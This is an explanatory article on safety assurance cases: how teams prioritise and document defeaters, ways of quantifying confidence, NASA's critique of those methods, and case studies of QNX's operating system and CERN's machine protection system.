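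A team can't leave every kind of doubt as residual. If someone suspects that a reasoning step is wrong, so that the subclaims don't establish the parent claim, Bloomfield and Rushby insist that the team investigate and eliminate the doubt. If everyone accepts the step but finds its written justification unconvincing, Bloomfield and Rushby would prefer a better justification, but the team might be able to leave that doubt as residual.

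The threshold comes from what Bloomfield and Rushby call "best-efforts expert review". Barrett and colleagues found that Assurance 2.0 has no method for carrying out the risk assessment, and they had difficulty applying it to cyberattacks of a kind nobody has seen before. Since a developer can't test an AI system for unknown attacks, the safety case relies on monitoring after release to detect them. This leaves a residual doubt about whether the monitoring would work quickly enough. To accept that doubt, experts would have to estimate how likely and how harmful an undetected attack would be, but nobody can describe these attacks in advance. Barrett and colleagues suggest putting more weight on resilience, the ability to limit the harm from an unexpected event. That may be a better plan, but it needs its own evidence and doesn't provide the missing estimate.

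### Which defeaters to resolve first

Assurance 2.0 requires a team to deal with every defeater eventually, but the order affects how much work it wastes. A team might spend a month on the usage logs, only to find that another defeater forces it to redesign the keypad. After release, the order can also determine how long people use an unsafe system. Barrett and colleagues propose sorting defeaters in three stages:

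1. Start with those that threaten the logic of the argument, for example by challenging a reasoning step.
2. Next, take those that would require the widest changes to the system or the argument if they turned out to be true.
3. Give each of the others a score, and work from the highest score down.

The score is

*score = (w₁ × probability + w₂ × impact) ÷ (w₃ × effort).*

Probability is the team's estimate of how likely the defeater is to be sustained. Impact is how much the probability assigned to the top claim would rise if the team refuted the defeater. Effort is a subjective estimate, from 0 to 1, of the work needed to resolve the defeater. The team chooses the three weights in advance.

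Barrett and colleagues apply this to part of a safety case about cyber misuse. The claim is that the developer can detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take its system offline within seven days. One defeater is that novel attacks have gone undetected for many weeks, and the other is that managers under pressure to keep the system online have ignored shutdown procedures. Barrett and colleagues judge that neither belongs in the first two stages, so they score both with all weights set to 1. The figures are hypothetical.

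| | Slow detection | Ignored shutdown procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of being sustained | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Confidence in the seven-day claim now | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Confidence if the team refutes the defeater | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Impact | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Effort | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Score | (0.75 + 0.08) ÷ 0.6 = 1.38 | (0.65 + 0.03) ÷ 0.8 = 0.85 |

The team should therefore investigate slow detection first. But this doesn't test the formula much. Slow detection is more likely to be sustained, has a larger impact and takes less effort to resolve, so any positive weights would give the same order.

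The formula matters more when the factors conflict. For example, two defeaters might each need an effort of 0.5, but the first has a probability of 0.6 and an impact of 0.01, while the second has a probability of 0.2 and an impact of 0.30. With equal weights they score 1.22 and 1.00, so the team would start with the first defeater, even though it barely affects the team's confidence. Doubling the weight on impact changes the scores to 1.24 and 1.60 and reverses the order. Barrett and colleagues recognise that impact tends to be much smaller than probability and recommend testing how sensitive the order is to the weights.

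However, the weight on effort cannot change the order, because it divides every score by the same number. Barrett and colleagues intended the weight for teams with few resources, which may care more about effort. Raising effort to a power would serve that purpose, since a higher power would penalise difficult investigations more. The formula also leaves out the severity of the potential harm, so a team would have to consider that separately.

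The shutdown defeater's place in the third stage is also debatable. It attacks the sideclaim that a successful test of the shutdown procedure shows what would happen in a real emergency. Since a reasoning step depends on its sideclaim, a team could reasonably say that the defeater threatens the argument's logic and put it in the first stage, ahead of slow detection. Much of the outcome therefore depends on how the team classifies its defeaters before calculating anything.

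Barrett and colleagues also assume that defeaters are independent, though they note that this will often be wrong. One evaluation might resolve two defeaters, or a redesign that answers one might make another irrelevant. They leave methods for handling such connections to future work. Until those methods exist, the scores are probably most useful for starting a discussion about which investigations to combine or postpone.

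### Defeater Cards

Someone who reviews an answer to a defeater a year later needs to know more than its status. *Defeater Cards*, published in June 2026, presents a standard card for documenting a defeater, with its fields arranged under six questions. The four researchers behind the seven categories of defeater wrote it with two colleagues at Iowa State University. They analysed 46 papers on assurance cases and related areas, such as the documentation of AI models, for gaps and good practice, and derived 16 criteria for documenting a defeater.

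| Part of the card | Fields | Why they are there |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | Identifier, tag, type, version, date, status | To help people find the defeater, follow its history and see whether it is still open |
| What? | Affected part of the case, description, source | To show exactly what is in doubt, and whether the doubt came from a real event or is hypothetical |
| Why? | Rationale, underlying assumptions, severity or potential impact | To let reviewers check the reasoning and separate serious doubts from trivial ones |
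| Who? | People or tools involved, with their expertise | To reveal blind spots, such as a missing specialist or the biases of a language model |
| When? | Trigger, frequency, stage of the system's life | To help a team plan monitoring and return to a speculative doubt when conditions change |
| Where? | Component, operating conditions | To stop people from applying the doubt too widely or too narrowly |
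| How? | Monitoring and mitigation, their reliability and validity, limitations, residual risks | To let reviewers judge whether the response works and what it leaves unsolved |

There is also a space for comments, where people can record disagreements.

The researchers evaluated the cards using two examples they worked through themselves. They have also released a dozen other cards for seven safety-critical systems. They report that users wrote cards that reviewers could understand, but they don't give the number of users or any measure of quality, and they leave user studies for later. So there is no evidence yet that reviewers with cards catch more bad answers than reviewers without them.

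The two examples show what a reviewer can learn from a card. One concerns a drone that combines radar, cameras and radio signals to avoid other aircraft. When the sensors disagreed, the drone sometimes switched back and forth between "avoid" and "ignore", and it reacted late in two of eight test flights. The mitigation is to stop the camera from pointing too close to the sun, but the card also lists radar clutter as a cause, which this doesn't address. As evidence that the mitigation is reliable, the card cites 50 flights with stable results and good agreement with human labels. It doesn't give the rate of late reactions before and after the change, which is what a reviewer would most need. The researchers list this defeater as open, and the gaps in the card make it fairly clear why it should stay that way.

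The other example is a circuit built from DNA strands that has to detect the order in which its inputs arrive. Its timing drifted when the inputs came more than 20 minutes apart. The researchers list this defeater as mitigated, after a change to the length of some strands and the concentration of the inputs. A later test at intervals of 10 to 30 minutes gave results within 5% of the predicted timing. This is better evidence than the drone card offers, because the test included the conditions that had caused the drift and could have shown it again. The researchers also warn that the mitigation doesn't cover long-term storage.

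At 20 minutes each, writing a card for every one of the 640 defeaters in the earlier 500-box example would take more than 200 hours. The researchers acknowledge the trade-off and recommend starting with frequently changed systems that one team builds and another maintains, where people are most likely to lose track of the original reasoning.

### Signs of a sham elimination

A team can follow every rule in this section on paper without removing any real doubt. The Iowa State researchers warn of "defeater hacking", in which people leave out, misclassify or selectively include defeaters to make a case look robust. This can also happen without intent to deceive, when a deadline is close and the team needs to mark a defeater as closed. The table lists five common faults and how a reviewer might recognise them.

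| Fault | How it shows | What to ask |
|---|---|---|
| The team wrote weak defeaters to knock them down | Existing evidence answers nearly all of them at once, and none has led to a change | What is the most serious objection an outside expert would raise, and where is it? |
| The answer is an assertion | It restates the claim in other words or cites "engineering judgement" | What result would have convinced the team that the defeater was true? |
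| The evidence concerns an earlier version | The test report is older than the current design, or gives no version number | What has changed since the test, and could it affect the result? |
| Someone dismissed the defeater without a reason | The status changes to "refuted" or "addressed", but nobody has added an explanation | Who decided this, and on what grounds? |
| Nobody in particular accepted the residual doubt | The record says "the project" or "the team" accepted it, or gives no name | Who has the authority to accept this risk, and did that person do so? |

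Weak defeaters are the hardest fault to prove, because a good system will also survive most challenges. Their wording often shows that they are weak. "Unless patients cannot see the keys at all" is easy to refute and doesn't address the more difficult doubt that patients confuse two similar symbols. Vague wording is another sign of weakness. The Iowa State researchers found several published defeaters that amounted to little more than "Unless it doesn't work".

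An argument that cites a real test can also rest on a mere assertion. Barrett and colleagues give the example of an evaluation used to support the claim that an AI system lacks an ability, when its designers had assumed from the start that such systems lack it. The argument is circular, even though the case includes the test report a reviewer would expect.

Old evidence should be easier to spot. Bloomfield and Rushby attach a sideclaim to each piece of test evidence, stating among other things that the team tested the real product and followed a sound procedure. Someone has to support this sideclaim again whenever the product changes. Defeater Cards are of limited help here because their version field records the version of the defeater, and no field records which version of the system the evidence came from. A team that uses the cards could add the system version beside each test result.

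The cards have a similar gap for residual doubts, with a field for the remaining risk but none for the person who accepted it. To protect privacy, the "Who?" section records people's expertise rather than their names. A name alone would not be enough, since people on the Nimrod project with the authority to sign did so without a proper answer to the fatal hazard. Bloomfield and Rushby propose that the assessor finish with a "sentencing statement", a written judgement on whether the system is adequately safe. The assessor would also declare in it that they understand the system, have actively explored doubts and have identified what evidence could disprove the case. Someone could still sign such a statement carelessly, but they would be answerable for specific claims about what they had checked.

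## How much confidence the remaining doubts allow

Once a team has answered the defeaters it can, someone has to decide how much confidence the case deserves. Goodenough and colleagues at the SEI count the eliminated defeaters. Bloomfield and Rushby add up probabilities, and Diemert and colleagues grade confidence in words.

### Four out of six

In the keypad case, Goodenough and colleagues write their confidence that the markings are unambiguous as 4|6, which they read as "four out of six". The general form is i|n, where n is the number of defeaters the team has identified and i is the number it has eliminated. They call this a Baconian probability, after Francis Bacon.

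The map for this claim has eight defeaters, but only the six at the ends of the branches count towards the score, because they are more specific versions of the other two. Individual reasoning steps also have scores. The step from the usage logs to the claim has a score of 1|3 because two of its three doubts, about atypical users and atypical conditions, are still open.

A score of 4|6 means that the team has answered four of the six doubts it identified. It isn't a fraction, so it is not the same as 2|3 and doesn't mean that the markings have a 67% chance of being unambiguous. A team that had answered none of the doubts would score 0|6, but the markings might still be perfectly clear. Goodenough and colleagues call 6|6 "total confidence", but a team can reach it by answering every doubt it happened to think of.

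Under this definition, a team can make its score look better by adding trivial defeaters. Suppose it adds 14 doubts such as "Unless the keys have no markings at all" and eliminates each one at a glance. The score rises from 4|6 to 18|20, although the same two doubts remain open. An honest search can lower the score. If a reviewer finds a seventh credible doubt, 4|6 becomes 4|7, so a team that managers judge by its score has a reason to stop looking.

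The count also gives every doubt the same weight. Suppose two morphine pumps both score 5|6. On one, the remaining doubt is that a few patients with a rare eye condition might misread a key. On the other, it is that two keys look identical and one multiplies the dose by ten. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, point out that the SEI never defined how much confidence a team gains by resolving one more defeater.

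Researchers disagree about whether answering a doubt should increase confidence in an argument. The SEI holds that a team gains some confidence by finding and answering a doubt. The other view, which the rules of Assurance 2.0 follow, is that answering a doubt only returns the argument to where it was before anyone raised the doubt. On this second view, the keypad's four eliminated defeaters would add no confidence, and only the two open ones would matter.

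In practice, Goodenough and colleagues come close to the same position. They write that the denominator is "not so interesting" and that they care mainly about the remaining doubts, which explain why confidence is incomplete. Focusing on those doubts is a good answer to padding, because 4|6 and 18|20 leave the same two doubts. It also deals with the morphine pumps, if somebody reads the doubts instead of counting them. But a short list of doubts can also result from a poor search. A team that thought of one defeater and eliminated it has no doubts left, and neither does a team that thought of 60 and eliminated them all. The denominator is the only part of the score that distinguishes them, and it is easy to inflate.

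### The sum of doubts

Bloomfield and Rushby use ordinary probabilities, but only after people have judged the argument sound. Evaluators then estimate the probability of each claim that rests directly on evidence, and calculate the probabilities of the other claims from the bottom of the tree upward.

The doubt in a claim is 1 minus the confidence in it. Bloomfield and Rushby's more cautious rule is that the doubt in a parent claim is at most the sum of the doubts in its subclaims and its sideclaim:

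*doubt in the parent ≤ doubt in the sideclaim + doubt in subclaim 1 + doubt in subclaim 2 + …*

Suppose the keypad team is 0.99 confident that it has dealt with each of the three kinds of entry error, and 0.95 confident in the sideclaim that there are no other kinds. The doubts are 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.05, which add up to 0.08, so confidence in the parent claim is at least 0.92.

Confidence in the parent claim falls quickly as subclaims are added. Twenty subclaims at 0.95 each contribute a doubt of 0.05, for a total of 1, so confidence in the parent claim is zero even if the sideclaim is certain. If the subclaims were independent, the team could multiply their probabilities instead, which would give 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36.

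The two answers differ because adding the doubts gives the result for the worst case, in which no two subclaims are ever false together. Suppose there are 100 equally likely possible worlds, and each of the twenty subclaims is false in five of them. In the worst case, at least one subclaim is false in every world. Independent subclaims are sometimes false together, which leaves about 36 worlds in which all of them are true. If all twenty depend on one shared assumption, they could be false in the same five worlds, which leaves 95.

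| Subclaims and sideclaim | Doubts never coincide (sum) | Doubts are independent (product) | Doubts coincide as much as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three subclaims at 0.99, sideclaim at 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Five subclaims at 0.90, sideclaim at 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.90 |
| Twenty subclaims at 0.95, sideclaim certain | 0 | 0.36 | 0.95 |

The sum is exact when no two doubts can be true together. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* incorrectly gives the condition as independence.

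Bloomfield and Rushby expect a reasonable estimate to lie between the sum and the product, but the last column shows that it can be higher than both. In one of their examples, a single operating system kernel keeps tasks separate in both time and memory. If the main worry is a bug in that kernel, the claims about time and memory will probably both be true or both be false. With confidence of 0.95 in each claim, the product would be 0.90, but the actual confidence in both together could be close to 0.95.

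The sum is also conservative because it leaves out cases where the parent claim is true even though a subclaim is false. The reactor that needs only one of its two pumps is an example. But the result is a lower bound only if the reasoning step holds and the estimates at the bottom are right. An engineer who is overconfident about every subclaim will also be overconfident about the parent claim.

### A guide for effort

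Under either rule, the shape of the argument does not affect confidence in the top claim. With the sum, the doubt in the top claim is the total doubt in all the evidence and assumptions at the bottom, so 100 items with 0.99 confidence each reduce confidence to zero. Bloomfield and Rushby give an example with four levels, where every claim rests on three subclaims and a sideclaim and everything at the bottom has 0.99 confidence. Confidence in the top claim falls below 0.1 with the product and to zero with the sum.

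Barrett and colleagues found the same problem in a much smaller argument, the frontier AI paper's seven-day claim about cyberattacks. With illustrative confidences of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8 in the three main subclaims, the sum gave zero and the product about 0.2. Reaching 95% would have required about 99.3% confidence in each of the seven components, because their doubts can total at most 0.05. Barrett and colleagues think this would be extremely difficult for any component, and the seven-day claim is only part of a larger case. They add that an argument that supports one claim in several independent ways might do better.

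The length of a modern aircraft's assurance case is a poor reason to conclude that the aircraft is unsafe. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that the calculation leaves out much of what makes an aircraft safe. Its control systems recalculate their outputs many times a second, so they often correct a rare error within the next few cycles, and redundant units can outvote a faulty one. The calculation also treats a weakly justified claim the same as one backed by a strong theory, unless somebody adjusts the figure by hand.

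Adding evidence doesn't always lower confidence either. DO-178C, a standard for aircraft software, lets engineers check less critical software directly against its high-level requirements. For more critical software, they also have to write detailed low-level requirements and check each step separately. The extra step adds a source of doubt, but engineers can check two small steps more reliably than one large one. In round numbers, two steps at 0.99 confidence each leave a total doubt of 0.02, whereas one large step at 0.90 leaves 0.10.

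Bloomfield and Rushby therefore use the total to find the weak parts of a case and to compare ways of spending money on less critical systems, but not to decide whether a system is safe enough. They call the total's foundation unstable because it rests on human estimates that may vary greatly between assessors. In the keypad example, the sideclaim contributes 0.05 of the 0.08 total doubt. Halving the sideclaim's doubt would reduce the total by 0.025, while removing all doubt about one kind of entry error would reduce it by only 0.01, so the team should look for missing errors first. This comparison remains useful even if all the figures are somewhat too pessimistic. Clarissa can make weak areas easy to see by colouring claims red, amber or green according to thresholds the user chooses.

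A confidence figure would have a more ambitious use if people could trust it. Bloomfield and Rushby connect confidence that a system has no dangerous faults to its chance of failing when someone relies on it:

*chance of a critical failure = chance that the system is faulty × chance that a faulty system fails*

A regulator who assumes a system is faulty needs enough testing to show that it fails less than once in 1,000 demands. If the assurance case justified 0.9 confidence that the system had no such faults, testing would only need to show a failure rate below one in 100, since 0.1 × 0.01 is also one in 1,000. Bloomfield and Rushby admit that this simplifies the full theory. The version they recommend for predicting long-run safety needs a starting confidence above 0.9, which their generic calculations may not reach. They expect people to make the final decision by considering the whole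 case. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) therefore treat probability as one of four perspectives on confidence, along with logical soundness, the examination of doubts and the assessment of residual risks.

### Incremental assurance

A team can also use incremental assurance, which Diemert and colleagues developed in their 2023 paper on eliminative argumentation, to record how much confidence it has now and what would raise it. Under a defeater, the team lists the evidence it has and the evidence it expects to get. It then writes inference rules that assign each combination of evidence a level of confidence that the defeater is resolved. The levels are "unknown", "low", "moderate" and "high", and the team should give a reason for each rating.

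For example, a team may be unsure whether a sorting routine contains a defect. The team has inspected the code and run unit tests, which together justify moderate confidence that it does not. A formal proof would raise that confidence to high, but nobody has produced one yet.

The larger example draws on a safety case that Raytheon Canada developed for an air traffic system used by Nav Canada, which runs the country's air navigation services. Controllers give each aircraft a code that the software uses to identify it. If two aircraft in the same airspace have the same code, the software could show one aircraft's altitude as the other's, and controllers might let them fly too close together. Duplicate codes are not especially rare, so the claim is that none lasts longer than a tolerable number of seconds.

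One defeater is that an aircraft may arrive from another airspace with a code already in use. The team answers that the system will detect the duplicate and somebody will resolve it in time. Software tests, simulations and an analysis of past field data support the claim about detection. The simulations have two defeaters: the models might not represent the real system, and the simulated scenarios might cover too few operating conditions.

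The team addresses the doubt about coverage with evidence that it based the scenarios on real operations. This evidence alone justifies only low confidence. An analysis showing that the scenarios include the known hazardous situations would raise it to high, but that analysis isn't available. The low rating carries over to the higher levels of the argument, so Diemert and colleagues conclude that the team can't claim high confidence that it has resolved the defeater about arriving aircraft, even if its tests and field data are good.

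From this, the team can see which document to obtain next, and a reviewer can see why the rating is low. To get the same information from a sum of doubts, they would need a probability for each item. The coverage analysis would not resolve everything, because the doubt about the simulation models remains as a residual doubt and nobody has developed the claim that people will resolve duplicates in time. Diemert and colleagues leave open how much residual doubt a "high" rating can tolerate and how to combine different ratings, so two teams with the same evidence could reasonably write different rules.

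### What NASA's review found

Many researchers have proposed more elaborate calculations. Graydon and Holloway (2016), of NASA's Langley Research Center, examined twelve of them in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. Five used Bayesian networks, which link probabilities in a diagram. Six used Dempster–Shafer theory or related methods, which keep ignorance separate from disbelief. The other one used weighted averages.

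Supporters of these techniques had mostly offered a worked example with a plausible answer. Graydon and Holloway first tried to reproduce each example, then changed it to see whether the answer stayed plausible. They kept the original weights and formulas wherever they could, so that nobody could blame a strange result on their choices. They found counterexamples for nine of the twelve papers. Two of the other three papers had no example they could reproduce, and the third had one unsuitable for the test.

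The table gives three of the results. The first two come from the same technique, which they applied to an argument about 21 hazards.

| Change to the example | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence that one hazard is gone becomes very weak | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| The analysts treat 19 of the other hazards as a single hazard, with the same system and evidence | 0.77 | 0.08 |
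| Confidence that the hazard list is complete drops from 99.9% to 0.1% | 90% | 86% |

In the first row, the technique rates the argument acceptable even though one hazard may be uncontrolled, because good evidence about the other hazards masks the problem. Six of the twelve techniques could hide missing or contrary evidence in this way. In the second row, confidence changes greatly with no change to the system. Three techniques were sensitive to how analysts happened to divide up the hazards. In the third row, someone who completely distrusts the hazard analysis is still 86% confident that the system is safe.

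Another technique scored a hazard log on criteria that included whether a second person had verified it and whether there was information on the competence of the staff. Graydon and Holloway imagined two hopelessly incompetent engineers who worked independently and whose records documented their incompetence. Their log could still earn a very high score.

Graydon and Holloway found little evidence for the techniques. In one experiment, 31 master's students judged example arguments, but the researchers used the same data to set up their technique and to test it. In a survey about another technique, 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that it would make assessments more accurate, and the other eight were neutral. Graydon and Holloway doubted that the experts could know this without data on how well it worked. They concluded that nobody should rely on these techniques to decide whether to put a critical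 system into service until there is strong, direct evidence that the results are trustworthy.

### Which criticisms apply here

Graydon and Holloway did not examine the SEI's count or the sum of doubts, and incremental assurance came after their work, but their counterexamples are still a useful test of all three.

Summing doubts keeps strong evidence from hiding a serious doubt. If confidence that one hazard has been eliminated falls to 0.05, confidence in the parent claim can't be higher than 0.05, however good the rest of the evidence is. Distrust of the hazard list also limits confidence in the parent claim, because the sideclaim's doubt counts in full. Clarissa allows engineers to raise a figure by hand, however, which could hide a serious doubt again. The SEI's score can look good while one serious doubt remains open, as in 20|21, but the doubt stays on the list.

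The criticism about dividing up hazards applies to both methods. The keypad team could have written its doubts about users and conditions as one defeater, which would have changed 4|6 to 4|5. With the sum, twenty hazards rated at 0.95 each give zero, but two families of ten, also rated at 0.95 each, give 0.90. This discrepancy comes from the ratings rather than the arithmetic. A family of ten hazards should carry the combined doubt of all ten, but people who translate "confident" into a standard number may use the same number for a family as for a single hazard.

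The sum also lacks trustworthy input, as Bloomfield and Rushby concede. Incremental assurance avoids false precision by using words instead of numbers, but it still depends on the same kind of judgement. Graydon and Holloway also complained that few papers explained how to turn a confidence figure into a decision. Bloomfield and Rushby give no minimum figure for acceptance, but this is less of a fault in their method because they don't want the figure to decide anything.

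In their reply to the review, Bloomfield and Rushby write that all twelve techniques gave implausible results, although the NASA report has counterexamples for nine. They suspect the techniques failed because each tried to measure confidence and check the argument's soundness in one calculation. Assurance 2.0 checks soundness first. This is a fair answer to the example with very weak evidence, since an evaluator should reject that argument before calculating a total. Checking soundness first doesn't answer the criticism about dividing up hazards, because an argument over twenty hazards and one over two families can both be sound. In May 2024 they still planned to try the NASA examples once their tools were fully developed.

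### Later methods

Diemert objects that existing quantitative methods can't account for defeaters, and has developed one, Certus, that can. An engineer using it describes belief in phrases such as "very high" rather than numbers. As *Certus* (2025) explains, the software represents these phrases as fuzzy sets, which have gradual boundaries, and the engineer chooses a rule at each step for passing confidence up the argument. The engineer can also rate a claim directly, in which case the software ignores everything below it. This saves work in a large case but could hide a doubt further down. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) instead proposes subjective logic, which tracks belief, disbelief and uncertainty together.

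Graydon and Holloway had also questioned whether anyone could apply such methods to a full-sized case. One technique required nine probabilities for every reasoning step, and a large argument may have thousands of steps. Diemert and Weber (2026), in *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, estimated the effort for Certus and two older methods, one using Bayesian networks and the other Dempster–Shafer theory. Certus required the most complex decisions in the worst case but the least effort on average. These estimates come from a model based on published case studies, and one of the researchers invented Certus, so a trial with working engineers would be more convincing.

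How much effort a method takes is also separate from how accurate it is. Graydon and Holloway proposed three tests for any method meant to measure confidence. Different people who apply it to the same argument should get similar results, different but acceptable arguments for the same system should also give similar results, and systems with high scores should have fewer accidents. Diemert evaluated Certus for properties such as sensitivity, stability and scalability, but the evaluation did not include a comparison with accident records. Such a comparison would be hard for any method, because accidents are rare and companies generally keep their safety arguments confidential.

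## What engineering teams found when they used defeaters

Companies seldom publish their safety arguments, so there are few accounts of engineers using defeaters on real systems. The two most detailed come from BlackBerry QNX, which makes an operating system for cars and other safety-critical products, and from a team that studied the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. QNX found problems that six of its earlier assurance cases had missed. The second team mostly found doubts that the collider's engineers had already dealt with.

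### Seven assurance cases for one operating system

*Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* (Hobbs, 2019), a four-page paper by QNX engineer Chris Hobbs, describes the assurance cases QNX prepared for its operating system in 2010 and every year from 2012 to 2016. QNX wrote each argument twice, once in GSN because the external auditors expected it, and once as a Bayesian network, which could show the company's own safety engineers how much doubt there was about each part. All six cases satisfied the auditors. QNX received certificates under IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, and from 2013 also under the strictest level of ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles.

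For the 2018 certification, the engineers kept GSN but added eliminative induction, the SEI's earlier name for eliminative argumentation. They recorded every rebutting, undermining and undercutting doubt they could think of and tried to eliminate each one. Hobbs describes this as using confirmation bias "positively", because an engineer who sets out to argue that the system is unsafe will look for evidence of that, just as other engineers look for evidence that it is safe.

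They eliminated most of the doubts, but more than twenty turned out to be real problems that the earlier cases had missed. Some concerned QNX's procedures and others were technical. The engineers fixed the trivial ones immediately. Others needed slower changes to the company's processes, so QNX sent thirteen concession requests to its certifier, TÜV Rheinland. In a concession request, a company admits that it does not fully comply with a particular paragraph of the standard, sets out a plan to comply, and promises regular updates.

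QNX also stopped preparing the Bayesian network because the new version satisfied its own engineers as well as the auditors. Hobbs reports that this saved significant work.

### Asking for the exception

One of the problems concerned static analysis. QNX requires programmers who submit a code change for review to publish static analysis results with it. If the tool gives a new warning, the programmer has to declare and justify it, and the change needs an additional approval before it goes in.

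For the earlier cases, the safety engineers had always asked whether programmers were following this process. The programmers said they were, and an audit of some randomly chosen review requests supported this. In 2018, the engineers asked instead whether anyone could think of a time when the process had *not* been followed. Some programmers then said they had been worried for a while because they always published the results when they first submitted a change, but not always after making corrections the reviewer had asked for. A correction could therefore have introduced a warning that the reviewer never saw.

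The programmers had been honest when they answered yes to "Is the process followed?", because that question is about normal practice. A single exception is enough to answer the new question, and people can see from it that exceptions are worth mentioning. Hobbs thinks the programmers would have reported a serious safety issue anyway, but they had no good way to report a minor worry.

A random audit can easily miss a fault like this. Suppose one review request in twenty lacked the later results. An audit of ten requests would then miss the problem about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). If the auditor checked only that each request had some results attached, even a much larger audit would miss it.

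Hobbs gives two other examples. QNX regularly sends customers a document describing bugs that could affect safety and ways to work around them. The engineers deliberately doubted that this document was complete, accurate and on time. They could not immediately eliminate the doubt about timing, and when they investigated, they found that QNX had not always kept to the schedule. The company added a measure of punctuality to its quarterly quality review.

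The last example concerns fault injection, in which engineers introduce errors into the core of the operating system to see how it responds. The engineers asked whether they did this often enough, whether they targeted the most important data, and whether the artificial errors resembled the random errors that occur in use. They could not fully remove the doubt about resemblance, so they took steps to make the tests more realistic. This doubt is an undercutting defeater because the test results were valid but gave weaker evidence about real errors than was assumed in the argument.

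### Other explanations for the QNX result

This is QNX's own account, written by an employee who had already published on confirmation bias in safety cases. He describes only three of the twenty or so problems and does not rate how dangerous any of them were. But QNX had little obvious reason to exaggerate how much its six certified cases had missed.

There was also no control group, only a comparison between different years of work on the same product. This keeps the company and the type of software constant, but a team that examines a product for the seventh time can build on the first six attempts, and some of the problems may have arisen after the 2016 case. Hobbs does not report how many problems each earlier case revealed, so finding twenty might be less unusual than it sounds.

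In 2018 the engineers had both a new notation and new questions, and they may also have worked harder because they were trying the method for the first time. Hobbs acknowledges that all the problems he describes could have been found by ordinary audits, and adds, "However, they were not." This is a reasonable reply, since QNX had had several chances to find them. But nobody tried asking the reversed question in an ordinary audit. The static-analysis problem came to light because someone asked programmers for an exception, which any auditor could do without drawing a defeater.

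The fault injection example is better evidence for the method itself. Hobbs does not mention anyone at QNX who was waiting to report that the artificial errors were unrealistic. The doubt seems to have come from asking why a particular piece of evidence might not support the claim. Reviewers could ask this in a conventional review too, but eliminative argumentation makes the question routine for every reasoning step.

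### The case for the Large Hadron Collider

A single proton beam in the Large Hadron Collider has as much energy as an aircraft carrier moving at 12 knots. If the beam strays from its path, it can badly damage the machine. CERN's machine protection system watches for this and diverts the beam into a large graphite block, ideally within 400 microseconds of a failure. CERN developed the system over about ten years, at an estimated cost of $200 million.

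Viger, Joyce and colleagues describe in *Assessing the Usefulness of Assurance Cases* how three engineers from Critical Systems Labs and a doctoral student at the University of Toronto wrote an assurance case for the system. According to Millet, Diemert and colleagues in *Assurance Case Arguments in the Large*, the company had reviewed parts of the system for CERN more than a decade earlier, but the four writers had no prior knowledge of it. They worked from public papers and technical reports. After two weeks of reading, each writer spent about seven weeks on the argument for one of the system's four main parts. Five other engineers then spent two weeks reviewing the whole case.

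The finished case has 506 boxes, including 146 claims and 105 defeaters. One claim is that the interlock, which collects warnings from the rest of the machine, will pass on a request to dump the beam in less than 100 microseconds. Four defeaters describe ways this could fail, such as damage to the loop that carries the signal. The answer to that defeater is that the loop carries a continuous 10 MHz signal for as long as the beam may run. Damage stops the signal, which the system treats as a request to dump the beam.

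Before showing the case to CERN, the team rated how well the public documents dealt with each defeater. Three senior CERN engineers then checked the ratings, which led to 27 changes.

| How the public documents dealt with the doubt | Defeaters before CERN's review | Defeaters after it |
|---|---|---|
| They explain both the doubt and the answer precisely | 13 | 23 |
| They explain the doubt, but the answer is not simple or obvious | 50 | 57 |
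| They address the risk without explaining it in detail | 24 | 14 |
| They do not explore it | 6 | 3 |
| The risk remains unmitigated | 9 | 7 |
| The doubt is not relevant to the system | 3 | 1 |

Most of the changes resulted from the CERN engineers explaining a safeguard or pointing to another document. Ten defeaters (three unexplored and seven unmitigated) remained that the engineers considered relevant and the public documents did not explain in detail.

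The team's publications describe these ten differently. Millet and colleagues call them unmitigated risks that CERN's experts confirmed. *CERN LHC Machine Protection Assurance Case Argument* (Joyce, Millet and colleagues, 2023) states that the method revealed no previously unknown vulnerabilities, only gaps in the public documentation. The second description is safer because the team saw only public documents, and CERN's engineers may know answers that those documents omit.

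That result is much smaller than QNX's, but the task was also harder for the method. The collider had been running for years. QNX's engineers could ask the programmers directly, while the collider analysis relied on documents written by the people who had designed its protection. Those designers had little reason to write about a safeguard that people sometimes skipped, so a problem like the missing static-analysis results would probably not have appeared in the documents.

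### Doubts that crossed between subsystems

The defeaters at CERN were more useful for showing how the parts of the system depend on each other. Each writer had concentrated on one part, and some of the doubts could not be answered within it. For example, the equipment that dumps the beam can absorb stray particles unless the beam is abnormally dense, but that equipment does not control the density. The writer of the branch about dumping therefore had to leave the defeater open until the team connected it to the branch about beam monitoring, which explains how the collider keeps the density normal.

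The team found six connections of this kind, all under defeaters. Viger and colleagues report that unresolved defeaters became a central topic of the team's meetings because they showed where one writer needed another's knowledge. Joyce and colleagues report that CERN's experts were particularly interested in these connections. A conventional case could have included the same connections, but a writer whose branch appears complete has less reason to ask a colleague about it.

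Millet and colleagues also tracked how quickly the writers added new defeaters. They used this rate to judge when the writers understood the collider well enough to ask CERN's experts probing questions.

In *A discussion on the use of Eliminative Argumentation*, Rees, Casey and colleagues (2023) also used the case's claims and open doubts to derive 19 performance indicators for CERN, such as whether more than one badly timed beam dump occurs in a year. CERN's engineers found the indicators reasonable, but their existing system for analysing faults already covered most of them. Rees and colleagues take this overlap as confirmation that the indicators were good. It also means that CERN gained few new measurements, although the discussion helped identify some possible losses that people may not have recognised.

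### The scores and the cost

Viger and colleagues report a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.94 for the search for defeaters. Precision is the proportion of the team's doubts that CERN accepted as relevant, which was 102 out of 102, excluding three that the team had rated irrelevant. Recall is the proportion of all known relevant doubts that the team found, which was 102 out of 108. Of the six it missed, the team had wrongly dismissed two, and CERN's engineers created three by turning claims into defeaters and added one more.

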